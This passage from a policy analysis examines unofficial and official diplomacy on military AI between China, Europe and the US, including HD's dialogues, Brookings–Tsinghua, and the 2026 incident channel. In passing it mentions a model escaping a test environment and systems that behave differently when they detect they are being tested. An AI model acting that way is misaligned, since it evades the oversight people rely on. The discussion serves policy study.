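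2. **An officer accepts the advice.** The software recommends an interception, and the officer has little time to question it. A rule that someone must confirm the identification from a separate source, such as a camera or a radio call, could stop the error here.
3. **The patrol ship approaches.** The boat's crew does not understand the radio warning and flees, which looks like hostile behaviour. A shared radio procedure would give the crew a recognisable signal and a safe way to respond.
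4. **The other state reacts.** Its coastguard sees a warship chasing its citizens and sends a vessel to protect them. The first navy's software may now treat the second vessel as further evidence of a threat. A direct line between duty officers would let one side ask what is happening and the other admit a possible mistake.
5. **The incident becomes political.** The ships collide, and real and fake videos spread before either government knows the facts. If the two governments had already agreed to exchange data after an incident, they could establish what happened before public anger limited their options.

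The participants proposed introducing confidence-building measures in phases. States would first deal with technical problems such as bias and reliability, and learn how the other side's technical approach differs from their own. That phase corresponds to the first step in the example. States would also cooperate and share information more so they could respond quickly to incidents, which would help in the last two steps. For the second step, participants recommended slowing AI-assisted decisions at critical stages, with a person keeping final authority.

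Starting with technical work makes sense because a navy can test its own software without anyone's permission. Exchanging information is harder because a navy that tells a rival its software confuses fishing boats with warships also reveals how to hide a warship. States may therefore share general testing methods long before they share the failures they find, although knowing about the failures would be more useful in a crisis.

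Several of these remedies would work just as well without AI. A common radio procedure, for example, helps whether a machine or a tired lookout made the original mistake. This is an advantage for HD, which can draw on forms of cooperation that coastguards already know. HD had earlier facilitated talks among maritime law enforcement agencies that led to principles for preventing incidents at sea between China, Vietnam, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines. Only the tests in the first step and the independent check in the second are specific to AI.

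### What the Chinese and European experts left unsettled

The experts agreed that the risks are urgent and that dialogue should continue. CISS and HD acknowledge that Chinese and European participants had different priorities and perspectives on some issues, but do not say which issues or who took which side. The challenges they list suggest where governments would struggle to agree. For example, countries have different rules on data access and algorithm disclosure, and private companies now control much of the technology that governments would have to regulate.

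Slowing down decisions may be the hardest proposal to carry out. Armed forces buy decision-support software partly to act faster than an opponent. In the 2024 consultations, Afina found that states generally saw military AI as a force multiplier. A navy that builds in a pause will expect to be at a disadvantage unless it believes its rival will do the same, and an outsider cannot easily check how long an officer looks at a screen.

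The dialogues also seem to have been held at some distance from government, since the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and HD recommend inviting defence, foreign policy and governance officials as observers in future. The dialogues could plausibly reach Chinese policymakers through CISS, which does research commissioned by several ministries, including the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but this does not show that a ministry acted on them. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) gives 17 June as the last day of the UN's first informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva. CISS posted the summary, dated April 2026, on its website the next day, so diplomats at that meeting could not have used the website version, though participants may have passed on their ideas privately.

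### Japan and South Korea

In 2025 HD also convened what it calls the first bilateral expert dialogue between Japan and South Korea on governing military AI. Defence, legal and technology specialists discussed the risks of escalation and possible confidence-building measures. HD says it wanted to strengthen preventive diplomacy and help shape regional norms for responsible military AI.

The mix of specialists was sensible because an engineer may know how often a system fails but not when a commander would rely on it, and a lawyer needs to know both to judge whether its use is lawful. HD has not published a joint text or named the participants. It says the meeting "broke down silos", which may be true of the participants, but outsiders can't learn anything about Japanese or South Korean policy from that statement.

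### Is there any work on civilian or frontier AI?

HD says on its website that its AI work "spans both military and civilian applications". In HD's 2024 annual report, Harland listed "AI safety" among the organisation's newer subjects. In AI research, that term often covers the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, including the possibility that people lose control of them. HD's published examples instead concern military targeting, escalation and the use of AI in weapons.

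On the public evidence, "AI safety" at HD mostly means reducing the risk that military AI starts or worsens a conflict, though HD may do other work in private. The REAIM exercise on police software is the closest to a civilian example. The consultation in Santiago covered law enforcement, border security and organised crime as well as the armed forces, because these are major security concerns in Latin America. Technology companies took part in the China–Europe dialogues, but the published summary concerns international security and does not propose rules for developing frontier models.

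### Has any state adopted HD's texts?

HD does not report that any state has adopted, endorsed or cited the draft Code. HD and CISS also do not report that any government has taken up the measures from the China–Europe dialogues. Officials can use an idea without crediting a private foundation, and HD might not disclose this in order to protect them. But HD publicises uptake in other fields, even when it is incomplete. For example, it disclosed that recommendations from its China–India cyber talks were under official review.

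The maritime dialogue that HD set up in the Bay of Bengal in 2021 is a more revealing comparison. In 2022, maritime law enforcement agencies from five countries around the bay, including India and Myanmar, took part in a tabletop exercise that HD ran in Delhi, and their representatives said they were interested in common guidelines. By the end of 2024, states were reviewing a draft. HD's annual report for 2025 said that the states had accepted the principles and that formal adoption was likely in 2026.

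The agencies that would have to follow the Bay of Bengal principles were involved from an early stage, and the rules would help them manage encounters that their crews already face. Academics and former officials drew up the AI Code, which would restrict technology that armed forces hope will give them an advantage. The Structured Dialogue is more like the Bay of Bengal process because serving officials attend, but HD has not yet reported a draft that they could take back to their governments.

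## How does HD compare with other unofficial AI diplomacy, and does such diplomacy change what states do?

HD is one of many organisations that bring Chinese and Western experts together to discuss AI. Shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) described an informal network of such talks at think tanks and universities. The table compares HD with four other efforts, two on military AI and two on the safety of frontier models.

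| Effort | Convener | Participants | Subject | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD's AI talks | HD, with Tsinghua's CISS for the China–Europe meetings | Experts and former officials, with serving officials at some meetings | Military AI | A summary of the China–Europe talks, but not the text of the draft Code |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Brookings and CISS | American and Chinese experts on technology and national security | Military AI | Commentaries and a glossary |
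| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Safe AI Forum and partners | Senior AI scientists from China and the West | Frontier AI safety | Signed statements |
| Company talks in Geneva, 2023 | The Shaikh Group | Western AI companies and Chinese experts | Frontier AI safety | None, apart from press reports |
| Five-power roundtables | Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) | Experts from China, France, Russia, the UK and the US | AI in nuclear command | No commitment by the five states |

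### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is the closest to HD's work, and CISS is the Chinese partner in both. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have met regularly in neutral countries since October 2019, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. According to Brookings' early 2024 commentary *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they had agreed by then that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that a human must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

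The teams also began a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six entries, including lethality, unmanned systems and autonomous weapons systems. They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published, rather than trying to write common ones.

Differences in definition can change what a promise covers. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China used the term only for weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they are activated. The Pentagon applies it to any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, even if an operator can stop it. A ban on "autonomous weapons" would therefore cover far fewer systems under the Chinese definition than under the American one, and two governments could sign it without noticing that they disagreed about what it banned.

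The dialogue between Brookings and CISS has since turned to military crises that AI systems might start or worsen, which is also the subject of HD's recent meetings. The two institutes have run their dialogue without a mediator, so American and Chinese experts may not need one. HD's advantage is clearer in its meetings of officials from several regions, which two national institutes would find harder to convene.

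### Scientists, companies and the nuclear powers

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the most open of the five. Their participants, who have included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, sign public statements under their own names. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" for AI development, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Anyone can read and criticise these texts, which is impossible with HD's Code. But scientists who sign as individuals have less reason to work out what a defence ministry could accept.

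The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. It named the convener as the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation known mainly for its work in the Middle East. These talks are easy to confuse with HD's work because a private mediator held them in Geneva. They included people who build frontier models, whereas most participants in HD's early AI work came from universities or had left government.

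GCSP, a Swiss-backed centre for security training and policy, has gathered experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to discuss AI in nuclear command. Russia's inclusion matters because Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and takes no part in a US–China channel. The narrow subject makes it easier to tell whether the experts are making progress. However, each country's command system is among its most closely guarded secrets, which limits what the experts can explain.

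### How unofficial talks might reach governments

Participants can carry ideas into government. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, two American members of the Brookings dialogue, worked in the White House under Barack Obama, and CISS does research for Chinese ministries. These connections give participants someone to brief, but they don't show that officials acted on what they heard. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded beside a UN conference, Edelman said that unofficial talks can never have more access than official ones, and that he hoped they contributed better ideas.

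Shared vocabulary is a second way unofficial diplomacy could change what states do. Negotiators could use the glossary, but there is little sign that they have. After the September summit, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same agreement but still used the term "artificial intelligence". If the governments cannot agree on a name for the technology, they are some way from agreeing on definitions of autonomy.

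Unofficial groups can also give officials a ready draft. HD's Code and the scientists' red lines were both meant to serve this purpose, but no government has publicly adopted either. The Financial Times reported that proposals from the Shaikh Group's meetings fed into discussions around a UN Security Council session and the British AI summit in 2023. This is weak evidence of influence, because many companies, campaigners and officials were sending proposals to the same events.

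The best argument for Track II is that it lets governments test a proposal with little political risk. Edelman told Hass that experts can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". He said officials lack the time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies". But deniability also keeps outsiders from seeing whether the talks succeed or fail.

### Did unofficial talks produce the Biden–Xi statement?

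On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together. Brookings and CISS had reached the same understanding at least nine months earlier, so this is the strongest case for Track II's influence on military AI.

The order of events is consistent with the unofficial talks having influenced the two governments. In their commentary, the Brookings participants wrote that they had worked discreetly partly to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. The two texts are also worded fairly similarly. Both concern the *decision* to use nuclear weapons, whereas the United States, Britain and France had pledged in 2022 to keep humans involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out such a decision.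 The narrower promise would still allow software to detect a launch or recommend a response.

There are other explanations, though. The American position was already official policy in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. The American and Chinese governments also held official talks on AI in Geneva that month. So the United States did not need Track II to suggest the idea, and China could hear the request directly. The narrow wording may have been the most China would accept without discussing its command system.

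China also gave up very little. There is no sign that it planned to let a machine decide on a nuclear strike, and the statement did not require inspections. An agreement that required so little might have happened without years of preparation.

Good evidence that the dialogue caused the statement would be a negotiator's account or a draft that the experts passed to officials. Neither Hass nor Edelman offered such evidence in their 2026 conversation, or even listed the statement among the dialogue's achievements. The dialogue could plausibly have had a smaller effect, because American officials could have learned from it that Chinese experts had no objection in principle, which would have made it less risky to ask for the statement.

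The official Geneva talks give that view some support. Hass called them "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which had left each side expecting a different agenda. By then the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had been meeting for more than four years, so either officials did not use what the experts had learned or it did not help them much. Hass also said that progress in the unofficial talks was "very jagged", with long spells in which nothing seemed to happen. If so, the talks are hard to judge, because participants can describe any failure as a lull before a breakthrough.

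### Official diplomacy in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first exchange took place in September, during the eighth round of US-China trade consultations.

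At the Washington summit that followed, the governments agreed to hold the dialogue regularly, set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The incident channel resembles the confidence-building measures that HD and Brookings have discussed for years, but it was also an official American proposal before the leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Nobody has publicly traced it to a particular Track II meeting.

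The channel still lacks basic rules. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House had not defined an incident. Without a definition, a duty officer cannot know whether to report a model that has escaped a test environment but done no damage. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also said before the talks that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

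Experts then proposed ways to fill the gaps. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with core Track II participants and people involved in the Chinese negotiations. It listed three subjects for the next round:

- a common way to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major one
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail
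- a wider framework that gives China a full part and lets more countries be heard

At an October event at Brookings, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, suggested starting with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hoped the next round would turn the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quoted both. In this case the governments chose the subject and the experts worked on the details afterwards, so official and unofficial diplomacy influenced each other.

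The next round was due in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the two governments would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as scheduled for that month, and neither government appears to have published results.

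Bessent told CNBC that the leaders at the Shenzhen summit had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, the principle would extend well beyond nuclear weapons. However, Bessent also described the agreement as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is a much weaker promise, because a commander could personally order an operation in which drones then choose their own targets.

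Bessent's account is American, and no published joint text shows which version the leaders accepted. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The dispute over wider rules also continued at the summit, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

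The setting of the official AI dialogue may matter as much to HD as its content. The dialogue grew out of trade consultations, with the Treasury secretary in a leading role, and much of its agenda concerns incidents involving frontier models. The company talks and the scientists' dialogues are closer to that agenda than HD's work on targeting and escalation is. HD's natural counterparts are the officers and diplomats who work on military crisis communications.

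The multilateral record is worse. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first REAIM summit on military AI in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, after regional consultations that HD had supported, the United States endorsed the summit's blueprint but China did not. Only 35 of the 85 countries present joined the declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China was among them. HD's exercises may have helped officials from smaller states understand the subject, but they did not keep the two leading AI powers in the process.

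The UN held its first informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. These are open to every member state, including those without advanced AI, and let experts present their ideas publicly. Because the exchanges were informal, they did not commit states to any limits. Edelman and Xiao Qian, his counterpart from CISS, spoke together at a separate UN conference in Geneva at about the same time, which suggests that Track II can reach a multilateral audience more easily than it can influence a national government.

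### Objections to the talks

A common worry is that experts will give away useful knowledge. In October, Sheehan proposed technical exchanges on how to contain dangerous models and how to test systems that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Sharing this knowledge could protect both countries from an escaped model, but it could also help a rival train powerful models sooner, since better containment makes training less risky.

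Former American officials have answered that talks give the United States insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). But China can learn the same things about the United States, so this answer holds only if the United States learns at least as much as it reveals. The glossary avoided this problem by using published definitions. Chan's plan to begin with public information about incidents would also reduce it, but each side would learn less that is new.

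Another objection is that talks let governments look responsible while they carry on as before. Bessent said the Shenzhen agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the same week. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators were also suspicious, believing that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead.

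The objection is strongest if the talks displace an agreement that was otherwise within reach, but there is little evidence that one was. James Andrew Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework for now. He said the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the necessary data. Sheehan had a more modest aim, something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. That is a reasonable defence of the talks if they produce an incident channel that people use, but a poor one if the channel remains undefined.

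Critics also suspect that participants, especially Chinese ones, only repeat official positions. This is hard to rule out when an institute depends on its government for access and commissions. Even if they do, an accurate account of an official position can still correct a mistake, as the glossary was designed to do. Chan argued in October that Beijing's official approval matters a great deal because Chinese participants then know they may engage. Close ties to government therefore help experts convey messages but make their thinking less independent. The scientists' dialogues offer more independence but less access than HD's meetings of serving officials.

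The same institutions also keep reappearing. CISS is one, and another is the Berggruen Institute, which has supported both the Brookings–Tsinghua talks and the scientists' 2024 meeting in Venice. In August 2026 the Asia Society and the Chinese Communist Party's international department hosted about 40 people in Beijing for a Track 1.5 dialogue that included AI on its agenda. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) lists John L. Thornton among the participants. He co-chairs the Asia Society's board, and Brookings' China centre is named after him.

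Members of a small circle remember what the other side said years ago and know each other well enough to speak frankly. But a small circle also makes agreement look broader than it is. HD's China–Europe group and the Brookings–Tsinghua teams both recommend human control over military AI, and in both cases the Chinese support comes largely from the same institute.
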